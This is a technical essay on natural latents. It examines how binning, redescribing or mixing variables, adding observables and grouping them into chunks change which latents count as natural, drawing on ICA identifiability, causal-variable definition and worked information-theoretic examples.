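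| Bin width | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kelvin | 0.026 bits | 4.13 bits |
| 0.1 kelvin | 0.26 bits | 1.11 bits |

The redundancy error reaches about 2.1 bits when the bins are 0.01 kelvin wide, and each further halving of the width adds about one more bit. Wide bins leave a large mediation error instead, as coarse rounding did in the gas example. The phrase "reasonable precision" in *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* does not specify how wide the bins should be.

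Even with the number of bins fixed, someone has to decide where the boundaries go. Physicists often work with 1/T instead of T. Two bins of equal width in T meet at 375 kelvin, while two of equal width in 1/T meet at about 333 kelvin, so a chamber at 350 kelvin is in the colder bin under the first scheme and the hotter bin under the second. Knowing the temperature's bin under one scheme still leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about its bin under the other.

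With 250 bins of equal width in T, each bin is 1 kelvin wide. With 250 bins of equal width in 1/T, the bins range from about 0.5 kelvin wide at the cold end to 2 kelvin at the hot end, so the redundancy error falls from about 0.052 bits at the cold end to 0.013 bits at the hot end. The average redundancy error is 0.026 bits in both schemes, because they have the same number of boundaries and T is equally likely to be near any of them. But the mediation error is about 0.11 bits higher for the bins of equal width in 1/T.

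None of this contradicts the invariance proof. Relabelling the bins after rounding changes nothing, but switching from T to 1/T before rounding produces a different latent. Calling bins "even" assumes a distance between temperatures, so the metric objection applies here in its original form.

The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable limits how much the choice of rounding can matter. Two rounded latents with small errors must nearly determine each other, regardless of the scale used for rounding. The two-bin latents can disagree only because each leaves about 11 bits of shared information unexplained. The choice of rounding matters when no rounding makes all the errors small, as with the thermometers.

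We could use the probabilities to place the boundaries, making each bin span the same number of standard errors of a reading. For these thermometers that gives bins of equal width in T, while for instruments with a constant error in 1/T it gives bins of equal width in 1/T. The result doesn't depend on how we write the temperature. However, this rule doesn't determine the number of bins, and it would give different bins for two instruments with different patterns of error.

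### Measuring redundancy without rounding

The conditional-information form of the redundancy error, I(Λ;X2|X1), requires no rounding. It equals the uncertainty about Λ given X1 minus the uncertainty about Λ given both observables, so any effect of the units cancels.

For the thermometers, let the latent be T itself, without rounding. The mediation error is zero because the thermometers' errors are independent. A second reading halves the variance of the best estimate of T, so it adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about T. This amount is the same if the latent is 1/T or log T. It is also the same for more accurate thermometers, because a second reading halves the variance however small it was. With the entropy form and fixed bins, by contrast, thermometers ten times as accurate would have about a tenth of the redundancy error.

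The post *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) reports the same half bit for a die of unknown bias. Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, both the same length. Adding Bob's run doubles Alice's sample, which roughly halves the variance of her estimate no matter how long the runs are.

The drawback of this form is that it allows stochastic latents, which may contain noise such as unrelated coin flips. A latent can then satisfy the conditions even if most of its content is impossible to infer from the observables.

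The conditional form is not always finite either. If the latent is the first thermometer's exact reading, the second reading leaves infinitely many of the latent's digits unknown, so I(Λ;X1|X2) is infinite.

### Coarser sensors

A change that loses information is not a separate redescription, because nobody can undo it. The data-processing inequality covers such changes. For any functions f and g,

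I(f(X1);g(X2)) ≤ I(X1;X2).

Processing each variable on its own can't increase the information they share. Suppose a sensor records only the sign of each of the two normal variables. The signs match about 86% of the time and share about 0.41 bits, compared with 1.20 bits for the full values.

Czyż's *Invariance of the mutual information and the profile* uses the same inequality to give another proof of invariance for continuous one-to-one changes. Neither making such a change nor undoing it can increase the shared information, so the amount stays the same.

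Some lossy changes are harmless. In the earlier example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, replacing each batch with its number of heads discards the order of the flips. The order carries no information about the coin's bias or the other batch, so the two counts still share about 3.9 bits.

In general, coarsening the observables can only lower the mediation error of a given latent, since it leaves less dependence for the latent to explain. It can only raise the entropy form of the redundancy error, since coarser observables carry less information about the latent. A latent that is natural under one sensor may therefore not be natural under a coarser one. For the two-bit strings with a shared first bit, a sensor that misses the first bit of X1 raises the redundancy error from 0 to 1 bit.

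Coarser sensors can also create a natural latent. Suppose each thermometer displays only the 1-kelvin bin that contains its reading, and the latent is still the 1-kelvin bin that contains T. The redundancy error rises from 0.026 bits to about 0.075, because a display no longer shows whether the reading was close to a boundary. But the mediation error falls from 4.13 bits to at most 0.075, because the displays no longer show where in the bin the temperature lies. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits for each error, the binned temperature is a natural latent for someone with the coarse displays but not for someone with the full readings.

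## What happens when a redescription mixes the variables?

The invariance proof covers any invertible change to a single observable, but not a change that depends on the value of another observable. Such a change also loses no information, but it can remove a natural latent or replace it with a different one.

### Three natural latents for the same three bits

In the earlier example of two-bit strings with a shared first bit, X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B), where the shared bit S and the second bits A and B are independent fair bits. The natural latent is S.

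The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose we leave X1 alone and replace the first bit of X2 with its exclusive-or with the first bit of X1. Both bits equal S, so the new bit is always 0. The observables are now (S, A) and (0, B), which share no information, so the natural latent is a constant.

Suppose we also include A in the exclusive-or. The new bit is S ⊕ S ⊕ A, which equals A. The observables are then (S, A) and (A, B), and the natural latent is A.

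Neither change loses information. Each joint state has the form (s, a, u, v), where s and a are the bits of the first string and u and v are the bits of the second. One change replaces u with u ⊕ s, and the other replaces it with u ⊕ s ⊕ a. Making the same change twice restores u, so each change is a one-to-one map on all 16 joint states, including the eight that never occur. The table gives the total of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors for each latent, in bits.

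| Latent | Second observable is (S, B) | Second observable is (0, B) | Second observable is (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the eight possible joint states still has probability 1/8, so the total uncertainty is 3 bits under every description. But the redescription replaces the first bit of X2, which is 0 half the time, with the constant 0 in (0, B), so the second variable's entropy drops from 2 bits to 1. The shared information, H(X1) + H(X2) − 3, therefore falls from 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit to 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

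People who use these three descriptions agree about the probability of every state, so no observation can show that one of them is wrong. Which descriptions count as mixtures depends on the variables one starts with, so mixing is no reason to reject the new ones. Someone who starts with (S, A) and (0, B) has to use an exclusive-or to get (S, B), so to them the original description is the mixture. Goodman's "grue" has the same symmetry, since a person whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (grue with the colours exchanged) has to mention a date to define "green".

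For two observables with finitely many values, swapping them is the only mixing redescription that preserves natural latents for every distribution. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. If the states differ in both X1 and X2, each observable reveals which state holds, and the natural latent is which state holds. If the states agree in X1 or in X2, the observables share no information and the natural latent is a constant. So a redescription that always preserves natural latents must map pairs of states that agree in at least one observable to pairs that also agree in at least one, and pairs that differ in both to pairs that also differ in both.

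The states form a grid, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. The redescription has to send every row and every column to a whole row or column. Two different rows never share a state, but a row and a column always do, so the rows must all become rows or all become columns. If they become columns, the redescription has swapped the observables. If they remain rows, the new first observable depends only on the old first one, and the new second only on the old second, so it is a separate redescription.

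### Rotating two correlated variables

Mixing has the same effect on continuous variables. Cubing two normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 preserved the 1.20 bits they share. Suppose we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives

U = (X1 + X2)/√2 and V = (X1 − X2)/√2.

The covariance of U and V is half the difference between the variances of X1 and X2, which is zero because the variances are equal. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so U and V have no mutual information. A rotation of 22.5 degrees would leave 0.82 bits of it.

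The earlier latent Λ, which caused the correlation between X1 and X2, still mediates between U and V. But V is now pure noise and carries no information about Λ, so the larger of the two conditional redundancy errors rises from 0.46 bits to 2.12, while a constant has no error.

If X1 and X2 are the positions of two particles of equal mass on a line, then U and V are their centre of mass and their separation, apart from constant factors. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner used this example in a 2023 critique of Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the programme that natural latents belong to. They pointed out that every definition Wentworth had proposed by then started from a division of the world into variables. They thought this mattered because reasonable divisions can give different results. For example, if the two particles are always on the same side of zero, each position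 reveals which side, but this redundancy disappears when the particles are described by their centre of mass and separation. Physicists use both descriptions, and the critics saw no clear reason to call one of them right. They added that copying a variable or merging several into one also changes what is redundant, and that nobody had a good theory for finding the right variables.

In their example, the scatter of the positions determines how much dependence the rotation removes. If the positions scatter around +1 or around −1 with independent normal errors of equal size, the centre of mass and the separation are independent. If the positions are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 0, the side is an exact natural latent between them. After the change of variables, the separation carries no information about the side, but it still has about 0.44 bits of mutual information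 with the centre of mass, because the particles can be far apart only when their centre of mass is near the middle of that side's range. The critics' point holds in both cases, since the side stops being a natural latent.

Wentworth replied that the universe's local structure strongly favours one way of dividing it up, but his later translation theorem with Lorell still takes the division as given.

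### Removing any dependence

Rotation removes all the dependence only in special cases, but another method works for any continuous variables with a joint density. Paediatric growth charts use it to convert a child's height into a percentile among children of the same age. Age and height are strongly dependent, but age and percentile are independent, because a tenth of the children of every age are in the lowest tenth for that age. Anyone who knows a child's age and percentile can also use the chart to recover the height. A child's stage of growth might be a rough natural latent between age and height, but there is no dependence between age and percentile for it to explain.

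In general, replace X2 by its conditional distribution function given X1:

V = F(X2|X1), where F(x2|x1) = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

V is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of X1, so it is independent of X1. For the normal variables with correlation 0.9, X2 = 1 is at about the 59th percentile if X1 is 1, but above the 99.99th if X1 is −1.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the version for any number of variables, which it calls the Darmois construction. The construction puts the variables in order and replaces each one with its conditional distribution function given all the variables before it. The resulting variables are always independent and uniform. A different order generally gives a different set of independent variables. So any set of continuous observables with a joint density has a redescription, and usually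 several, in which the natural latent is a constant.

Mixing the variables can also create a natural latent of our choosing. Let U1 and U2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and choose any yes-or-no fact about U1, such as whether its third decimal digit is even. Replace U2 with U2/2 if the answer is no and with (U2 + 1)/2 if it is yes. The new variable is in the upper half of its range exactly when the digit is even, and given the digit's parity, it is independent of U1. The parity is therefore an exact natural latent of U1 and the new variable. If any mixing is allowed, Gärdenfors's worry about people choosing their own conceptual space applies to natural latents too.

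### Why independence cannot identify hidden factors

Statisticians ran into this problem when they tried to recover the hidden causes of their data. Factor analysis explains measurements as weighted sums of unobserved factors, which the classical model assumes are independent standard normal variables. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, data cannot determine these factors. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the factors and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction the same.

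Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids the problem by assuming that at most one of the factors has a normal distribution. For example, if several microphones in a room each record a weighted sum of several voices, ICA can use this assumption to recover the voices, but not their order or loudness.

This is no longer true if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to construct a function of any two variables that is independent of the first. The conditional distribution function above is one such function. If independence were the only test, any observed variable could therefore count as one of the hidden factors, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

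Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers wanted networks to learn, without labels, a representation with a separate coordinate for each underlying factor of an image, such as an object's colour or position. The theorem shows that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps turn them into new factors with exactly the same distribution, even though every new factor depends on all the old ones.

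We can build such a map by converting each factor to a standard normal variable, rotating, and converting back. For two uniform factors and a rotation of 45 degrees, the values (0.9, 0.5) become about (0.82, 0.82), and (0.1, 0.5) become about (0.18, 0.18). Changing one old factor therefore changes both new ones, and a network that separates one set of factors mixes the other. Models built on the old and new factors give the same distribution of images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would therefore not help distinguish them.

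Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods and seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels. They left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, since real data may have structure that the theorem ignores. But a method has to assume something about that structure to exploit it.

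Several later methods do recover the factors, each using more than a single unstructured distribution. Some use the order of observations in time. Others use an additional observed variable, such as a class label, that changes the factors' distributions but leaves the factors independent given its value. A second, noisy view of the same factors can also be enough. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the mixing function, requiring small changes in different factors to move the observation in perpendicular directions. This rules out many of the standard counterexamples, including the Darmois construction in a large class of cases. But perpendicularity depends on a way of measuring angles between these directions, which is close to choosing a metric.

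These results make Wentworth's answer to Davis about the camera pixels look too optimistic. If an AI can try every invertible transformation of the pixels, so many will reveal conditional independence that finding it gives no reason to prefer one resulting set of variables to another.

### The same problem in causal modelling

Researchers who infer causes from statistics also have to choose variables, and Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, showed that mixtures of independent variables can be correlated. In his example, two particles have independent positions P1 and P2, each with a standard normal distribution, and neither affects the other. Spirtes redescribed them with C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. C and D have a correlation of 0.8, so they share about 0.74 bits of information.

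A correlation like this normally suggests that C causes D, that D causes C, or that they have a common cause. None of these is true here. Even the positions are not a common cause, because C and D only describe those same positions at the same moment in another way. The redescription therefore violates a basic assumption of causal inference, that variables with no causal connection are independent.

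Experiments don't reveal which variables are the real ones, because an intervention on one variable in either description is an intervention on both variables in the other. If P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 without touching the second changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C from 7 to 4 while holding D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4.

Spirtes granted that the positions seem to be the right variables here, because the particles occupy separate regions of space and nobody could reliably change C alone without coordinating actions in both regions at once. But this reason doesn't apply to much of what social scientists study. Inflation and gross domestic product do not occupy separate regions, and neither do a person's intelligence and personality. It also isn't obvious whether a trait like extraversion is a single property or a mixture of several.

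Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, which describe each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus an error. Eberhardt then examined how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could help choose between sets of variables. The conditions for natural latents provide fewer grounds for choosing, since they refer only to probabilities and not to interventions or simplicity.

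### When the probabilities limit the choice

There are fewer ways to mix variables that have only a few values. Spirtes noted that two yes-or-no variables can be mixed into two others in only finitely many ways, so the mixtures can have only finitely many degrees of association. Stretching continuous variables can make their density uniform, but relabelling discrete states doesn't change their probabilities.

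Suppose a system has four states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and we want to describe it with two independent bits. Independence requires P(00) × P(11) = P(01) × P(10), so we would have to split the four probabilities into two pairs with equal products. There are 24 ways to assign the two-bit labels to the states, but only three ways to form the pairs.

| Probabilities of 00 and 11 | Probabilities of 01 and 10 | Products | Information the bits share |
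|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.04 and 0.06 | 0.006 bits |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.08 and 0.03 | 0.035 bits |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.12 and 0.02 | 0.125 bits |

The products never match, so the bits are dependent under every relabelling. Because all four combinations also have positive probability, no relabelling gives an exact natural latent.

Sometimes the probabilities make the variables independent under only one description. Two tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Only one way of pairing these gives the equal products that independence requires, and it corresponds to treating the tosses as separate variables. With a fair coin all four probabilities are equal, so every relabelling of the outcomes as two bits gives independent bits.

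The three-bit example has more freedom because half of its 16 joint states never occur. The same changes work if S, A and B are biased, provided they are independent. Whenever an exact natural latent isn't constant, some combinations of values never occur, which gives a redescription more freedom to rearrange the others.

The four-state system would have the same freedom if its observables could take more values. For example, one observable could record the whole state and the other could record only whether it is one of the two most likely states. The second observable would then be an exact natural latent, but the same would be true if it recorded any other yes-or-no fact about the state.

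The limits also weaken if we accept small errors. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, a constant is a natural latent for the four-state system under the first pairing in the table but not under the other two. Redescription can bring variables with many values much closer to independence. Suppose we record the two correlated normal variables in steps of 0.01 and replace X2 with X2 minus 0.9 times X1, rounding the subtracted amount to the nearest step. Anyone who knows X1 can undo this change exactly, but the shared information falls from 1.20 bits to less than 0.0001 bits.

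## Does it matter which variables are observed and how large the chunks are?

Someone who never mixes variables still has to decide which ones to include and how to group them. Either decision can create or destroy a natural latent, and how easily this happens depends on the form of redundancy. Strong redundancy requires each observable to reveal the latent on its own. Weak redundancy requires only that the remaining observables together reveal the latent when any one is removed. These requirements are the same with two observables, but with three or more, a latent can meet the weak requirement and fail the strong one.

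### Adding one more observable

Let X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B) be the strings with a shared first bit, and add a third observable, X3 = C, a fair bit independent of the others. Under strong redundancy, a natural latent would have to be a function of X1 alone and also a function of C alone. Because X1 and C are independent, only a constant meets both requirements. But a constant doesn't explain the bit that X1 and X2 share, so the three observables have no natural latent. In the same way, every patch of a bike reveals the bike's colour, but the colour stops being redundant if we add a patch of sky.

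Tolerating small errors doesn't help. S has a redundancy error of 1 bit at X3, because C reveals nothing about S, and a constant has a mediation error of 1 bit. No latent has a lower total error. This follows from applying the bound on how much uncertainty a mediator can leave about a redundant variable to any latent Λ, with mediation error m and redundancy errors r1 and r3 at X1 and X3.

1. A constant mediates perfectly between X1 and X3, so H(Λ) ≤ r1 + r3.
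2. S is perfectly redundant over X1 and X2, so H(S|Λ) ≤ m. Λ therefore carries at least 1 − m bits of information about S, and H(Λ) ≥ 1 − m.
3. Combining these gives m + r1 + r3 ≥ 1.

Daniel C, in *Daniel C's Shortform*, gives a formula that shows the cost of each extra observable. With n observables, the strong redundancy errors add up to

Σ H(Λ|Xi) = nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ).

An unrelated observable raises n by one and adds nothing to the second sum, so it costs the whole entropy of the latent.

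S does satisfy weak redundancy, because it can be recovered from X2 if X1 is missing and from X1 if X2 is missing. The three observables are also independent given S, so S is an exact natural latent. It would remain one if any number of unrelated observables were added.

Adding a related observable can still change which latents are natural. In the parcel example, length and weight are independent if the four parcels are equally likely, so their natural latent is a constant. If we add length in inches as a third observable, any two of the three determine the length, and all three are independent given the length. Length is now a natural latent in the weak sense, although the duplicate measurement, which also changed the clusters, adds no information about the parcels.

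Another drawback of the weak form is that the latent combines everything that at least two observables share. If the observables are two readings of the tide in one harbour and two photographs of one robin, the weak natural latent is the height of the tide together with the features of the robin. This correctly summarizes the shared information, but nobody would call it a concept.

Sam Eisenstat's related theory of condensation avoids this by recording which observables each latent helps to explain. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* proves that a good condensation provides a weak natural latent for every subset of the observables, and a strong one when nearly all the information shared within the subset is common to all its members. In the three-observable example, S is a strong natural latent for the pair X1 and X2 but only a weak one for the full set. This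 removes the need to choose one list of observables, but it replaces a single latent with a latent for each list.

### Merging observables into chunks

Adding observables can easily break strong redundancy, but merging them into larger chunks preserves it. If the observables are independent given a latent, then so are groups of them, and a group reveals everything that its members reveal. A strong natural latent therefore remains one after any merger that leaves at least two chunks. Exact natural latents over the same chunks are unique up to relabelling, so merging can't produce a different one. Approximate strong natural latents also survive such mergers, because merging never raises the mediation error or the strong redundancy errors.

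This supports the partition test, but only for latents that already exist among the smallest pieces. The four bits that Alice and Bob grouped differently have no strong natural latent when each bit is a separate observable, so their groupings could disagree.

Weak natural latents lack this stability. In the example with the unrelated bit C, if we merge X1 and X2 into one chunk, the observables become (S, A, S, B) and C. Only one chunk now contains S, and the two chunks are independent, so the natural latent is a constant.

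Merging observables can also produce a latent that the separate observables lack. One roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, so the bias is far from strongly redundant over single rolls. When Wentworth and Lorell treat each of 1,000 rolls as an observable, the bias is approximately redundant in the weak sense, because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. But the error bound grows with the number of observables, and they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

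We can work out how much this helps for a simple latent, whether the die's chance of a six is above one in six. Suppose every combination of chances for the six faces is equally likely at the start. When mediation is exact, the uncertainty about a redundant variable given a mediator is at most the sum of the weak redundancy errors, one for each observable.

| Observables | Error with one missing | Bound on uncertainty |
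|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single rolls | 0.074 bits | 74 bits |
| Two batches of 500 | 0.10 bits | 0.21 bits |

A bound of 74 bits is useless for a yes-or-no fact, which has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. The bound is so large because even the full set of rolls leaves about 0.074 bits of uncertainty, and the sum counts this amount a thousand times. With two batches, each error is larger, but there are only two of them. The smaller bound also applies to every mediator between the single rolls, since a variable that makes the rolls independent also makes the batches independent. In this case, chunking gives a tighter bound for the same latent.

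However, the improvement depends on the form of the error. The conditional-information form measures only the information that the missing observable would have added. For the die's full set of chances, a missing roll would have added about 0.0036 bits and a missing batch about 2.5 bits. The sums are 3.6 bits for single rolls and 5 bits for the two batches, so chunking makes the bound slightly worse.

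*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains that the research moved from weak redundancy to strong because the weak form, though it covers more cases, has poor quantitative guarantees in practice. Strong redundancy over two or three observables is enough to match one agent's latent with another's, so researchers usually merge the data into two or three chunks.

Chunk size can also determine which concept qualifies as a natural latent. A single dog may have three legs, so we can't learn from one dog that dogs usually have four, but we can from a thousand randomly chosen dogs. If each observable is a single dog, strong redundancy admits only features that every dog displays, but if each is a large set of dogs, it also admits averages and proportions.

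### One set of measurements under several groupings

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* also includes a numerical test with a standard normal latent and 24 measurements of it, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The latent mediates perfectly between the measurements. A single measurement provides 2.14 bits less information about the latent than all 24 together, while any 23 provide only 0.03 bits less.

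The test used only the 24 separate measurements, but the standard formula for normal variables gives the errors for other groupings.

| Grouping | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 single measurements | 2.14 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 8 chunks of 3 | 1.45 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 4 chunks of 6 | 0.98 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 2 chunks of 12 | 0.49 bits | 0.49 bits |

The mediation error is zero in every row. With a tolerance of half a bit, the latent is a strong natural latent only for someone who uses two chunks. Larger chunks lower the strong error because each chunk contains more evidence. They also raise the weak error because leaving out a chunk loses more evidence.

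The post then built a new latent from the measurements, without using the original latent, by replacing each measurement with a random draw from its distribution given the other 23. The new latent had a mediation error of 0.001 bits, a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits and a weak redundancy error of 0.03 bits, almost the same as the original latent's errors. This shows that the method works on the partition it is given, but it doesn't help choose that partition.

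Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures both errors under several partitions of the same data. Wentworth expects many reasonable choices of chunks to give nearly the same latent if the chunks are large enough and far enough apart. His usual example is a model of a magnet, in which you can tell which way most of the atoms point from any of several distant blocks of atoms, but not from a single atom. His expectation is plausible for magnets and gases. For images, text or animals, it remains a conjecture that someone could test by cutting the same data into pieces of different sizes.

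### The dog that no atom reveals

A reader of Wentworth's work raised a harder case, in which no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces often do, especially if they contain DNA, but this isn't guaranteed for every system. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, one arm might be in the same position whether the machine is collecting material or travelling, and perhaps no small part would reveal which it is doing. One could instead use successive moments as the observables, since every full snapshot of a dog shows a dog, but this wouldn't explain how the dog relates to its atoms.

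Wentworth agreed that the problem was open. Strong redundancy is too strict here, because it requires every atom to reveal the dog. Weak redundancy only requires the dog to remain recognisable when any one atom is ignored, which is too weak because it would remain recognisable with a great many ignored. He suggested an intermediate condition, under which most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms should be enough to recognise the dog. He hoped to prove that the distribution of the atoms given such a latent has a simple form, with an error that shrinks as the required percentage does.

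A construction using exclusive-or shows that the simple version fails. It has 1,000 variables and a secret bit. Each possible group of 20 variables gets its own 20 random bits whose exclusive-or is the secret, one for each member. Any 20 variables, or 2% of the total, are then enough to recover the secret, but any 19 give no information about it. The secret therefore passes the test of random samples even though it can't be detected in smaller ones.

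Wentworth noted that this works only if each variable is enormous, because a variable needs one bit for every group it belongs to, or about 7 × 10^39 bits in this example. He thought a reasonable limit on the size of the variables might therefore rescue the idea.

A limit on size is unlikely to be enough, because a standard cryptographic method achieves the same effect with small variables. The secret is a number from 0 to 1,008, and it is the constant term of a polynomial whose other 19 coefficients are random numbers from the same range. The 1,000 variables are the remainders when the polynomial's values at the points 1 to 1,000 are divided by the prime 1,009. Any 20 of them determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, but any 19 give no information about the secret.

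Each variable now has just under 10 bits, about enough to record one coordinate of an atom's position to a thousandth of the width of a room. The secret also explains very little, since anyone who knows it and 19 of the values can calculate the other 981. The variables that describe a dog presumably aren't related in this way, so some other restriction on the variables might still let Wentworth's condition escape the objection.

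*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* takes a different approach to the dog. It calls information synergistic if a group of variables reveals it but no smaller part of the group does. Its example is a grid of 10,000 cells in which eight adjacent cells are switched on. The shape they form is a property of the whole grid, and small groups of cells carry almost no information about it.

The proposal adds a variable for any synergistic information in each group, and then treats all the variables alike. For every subset of this longer list, it then extracts the information that all members share and no larger subset shares. In the example with S, A, B and C, this would attach S to the pair X1 and X2, so the unrelated bit would not cause a problem.

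The method counts some information twice. For example, two independent bits and their exclusive-or make three variables but contain only 2 bits of information. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable, so 30 variables have more than a billion. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* therefore calls for heuristics to decide which subsets to examine. Someone has to choose those heuristics, and the method will miss any concept attached to a subset the heuristics skip. Adding exclusive-ors as observables also mixes the variables, which can create latents that the original list did not have.

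### Doughnuts and the search for good chunks

Another reader described an office that receives three boxes of doughnuts every day, where someone takes one doughnut from each box. All three boxes have the same proportion of big doughnuts to small ones. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same proportion of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 has a different one. The reader asked whether the extra connection between boxes 1 and 2 rules out a natural latent, despite what all three have in common.

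Suppose that the proportions are unknown and that each observable is a large sample from one box. Under strong redundancy, there is no good natural latent. Each sample reveals the proportion of big doughnuts, but this doesn't explain why the flavours in boxes 1 and 2 are related. The proportion of vanilla would explain that, but box 3 doesn't reveal it. This has the same structure as the example of the unrelated bit, with flavour in place of S.

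A commenter suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour. If we consider only the sizes, the proportion of big doughnuts is a natural latent for all three boxes. People seem to do something similar when they group a billiard ball with a planet because both are round, and with a spoon because both are manufactured.

The same commenter objected that almost everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else, so a thorough search will nearly always find some features with a shared latent. A method for finding concepts should produce "tree" from a thousand trees and nothing from a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, but a search over possible features would probably find something in the mixture too.

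Natural latents also depend on which features we observe. Suppose three doughnuts all have the same size, which is equally likely to be big or small, and each is independently vanilla or chocolate with equal probability. We can describe each doughnut by its size and flavour, or by its flavour and whether it is "matched", meaning either big and vanilla or small and chocolate. Both descriptions contain the same information. But the shared size is a natural latent over the three sizes, while the three facts about matching are independent, so their only natural latent is a constant. The proof that natural latents are unchanged when each variable is redescribed separately doesn't apply here, because keeping one feature and dropping the rest loses information.

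The commenter's remedy was to check how much of the original variables' information the chosen features retain, and to reject concepts that cover too little. The reader who had asked about the doughnuts suggested a more general method of searching over all ways to divide the data into chunks, finding the natural latent for each, and keeping the few that score highest on a measure of usefulness.

This brings back a value-laden choice if "useful" means useful to a particular agent. That position is close to Davis's, in which values determine the features and the data determine the rest. A mouse and a person could agree about every latent's errors and still keep different lists of latents. This dependence is weaker than clustering's dependence on a metric, because changing the ranking doesn't change which latents satisfy the conditions for a given division. But a mind that can keep only a few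 concepts will keep different ones if the ranking changes.

*Condensation*, a post about Eisenstat's theory, accepts this kind of dependence. It points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and recommends treating the initial variables as "questions of interest to us".

Latents can be ranked without reference to interests, but this also requires choosing a measure. If two 2-bit strings share 1 bit and two 1,000-bit strings share 10, the latent for the longer strings ranks higher by the number of bits shared, but the latent for the shorter strings ranks higher by the proportion shared, which is half rather than 1%. Neither measure has much to do with importance, since photographs of a room may share far more information about the wallpaper pattern than about whether a cat lives there.

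### Are there too many natural latents?

An objection about dogs makes the need for a ranking clearer. A collection of dogs has a natural latent, which contains what the dogs have in common. But each smaller collection seems to have its own natural latent, which also contains whatever else its members share, such as grey fur and three legs. Twenty dogs form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, and no mind could learn a separate concept for each.

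The objection is right that a mind must choose, but there are fewer natural latents than it implies. Natural latents summarise dependence, and two unrelated dogs can both be grey by coincidence. If someone already knows what dogs in general are like, seeing that one dog is grey doesn't help them predict the colour of an unrelated dog. Large random sets of unrelated dogs therefore all have the same natural latent, the general properties of dogs. Groups whose members are connected, such as litters and breeds, have further latents.

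Selecting dogs by their features is different. If someone collects only grey dogs with three legs, colour and number of legs are no longer uncertain, so they contribute nothing to the latent. But these dogs may share other things, such as gene variants common in grey dogs, and large sets of them would then have their own latent. Each selection rule that picks out a distinctive population gives one such latent, so there are still a very large number of them.

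One reply to the objection is that latents spread over more of space and time are more likely to matter. The common features of cats appear wherever there are cats, while the exact genome of one cat appears only in that cat's cells. An agent should therefore expect to need the concept "cat" more often than a concept for that genome, unless it knows it will spend a lot of time near that particular cat.

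This ranking has the advantage of using a physical quantity, but a critic replied that it measures the wrong thing. For most purposes, the world's cats may matter because of their combined effect on ecosystems, not because of the features each cat has. A mouse has to notice cats without being distracted by dust, even though dust is far more widespread. The exception for an agent that lives near one cat also makes the ranking depend on the agent's situation. Extent may be a reasonable first guess about relevance, but relevance also depends on the agent's interests.

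### Robustness to the choice of axes

Clustering seems to avoid the need to choose a particular set of features. A dog can be identified from its face, fur, bark or genome, so clustering animals by appearance should give much the same groups as clustering them by DNA. On this view, the kind of animal is a natural latent over the features of one individual, and the general properties of dogs are a natural latent over many dogs.

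A commenter objected that this only moves the choice from objects to properties. There are nearly unlimited features to compare, and people who think to look at fur, bark or genomes already have some idea of what dogs are like. A definition of "dog" that relies on this choice seems to assume the concept it is meant to explain.

In reply, Wentworth separated the problem of circularity from the choice of axes. He considers the circularity harmless. A clustering method uses the clusters' properties to assign animals to clusters, and uses those assignments to work out the properties. Together, these two requirements usually allow only a few solutions, just as two different equations can determine two unknowns. He also expects good clusters to stay the same whichever typical, varied set of axes someone uses.

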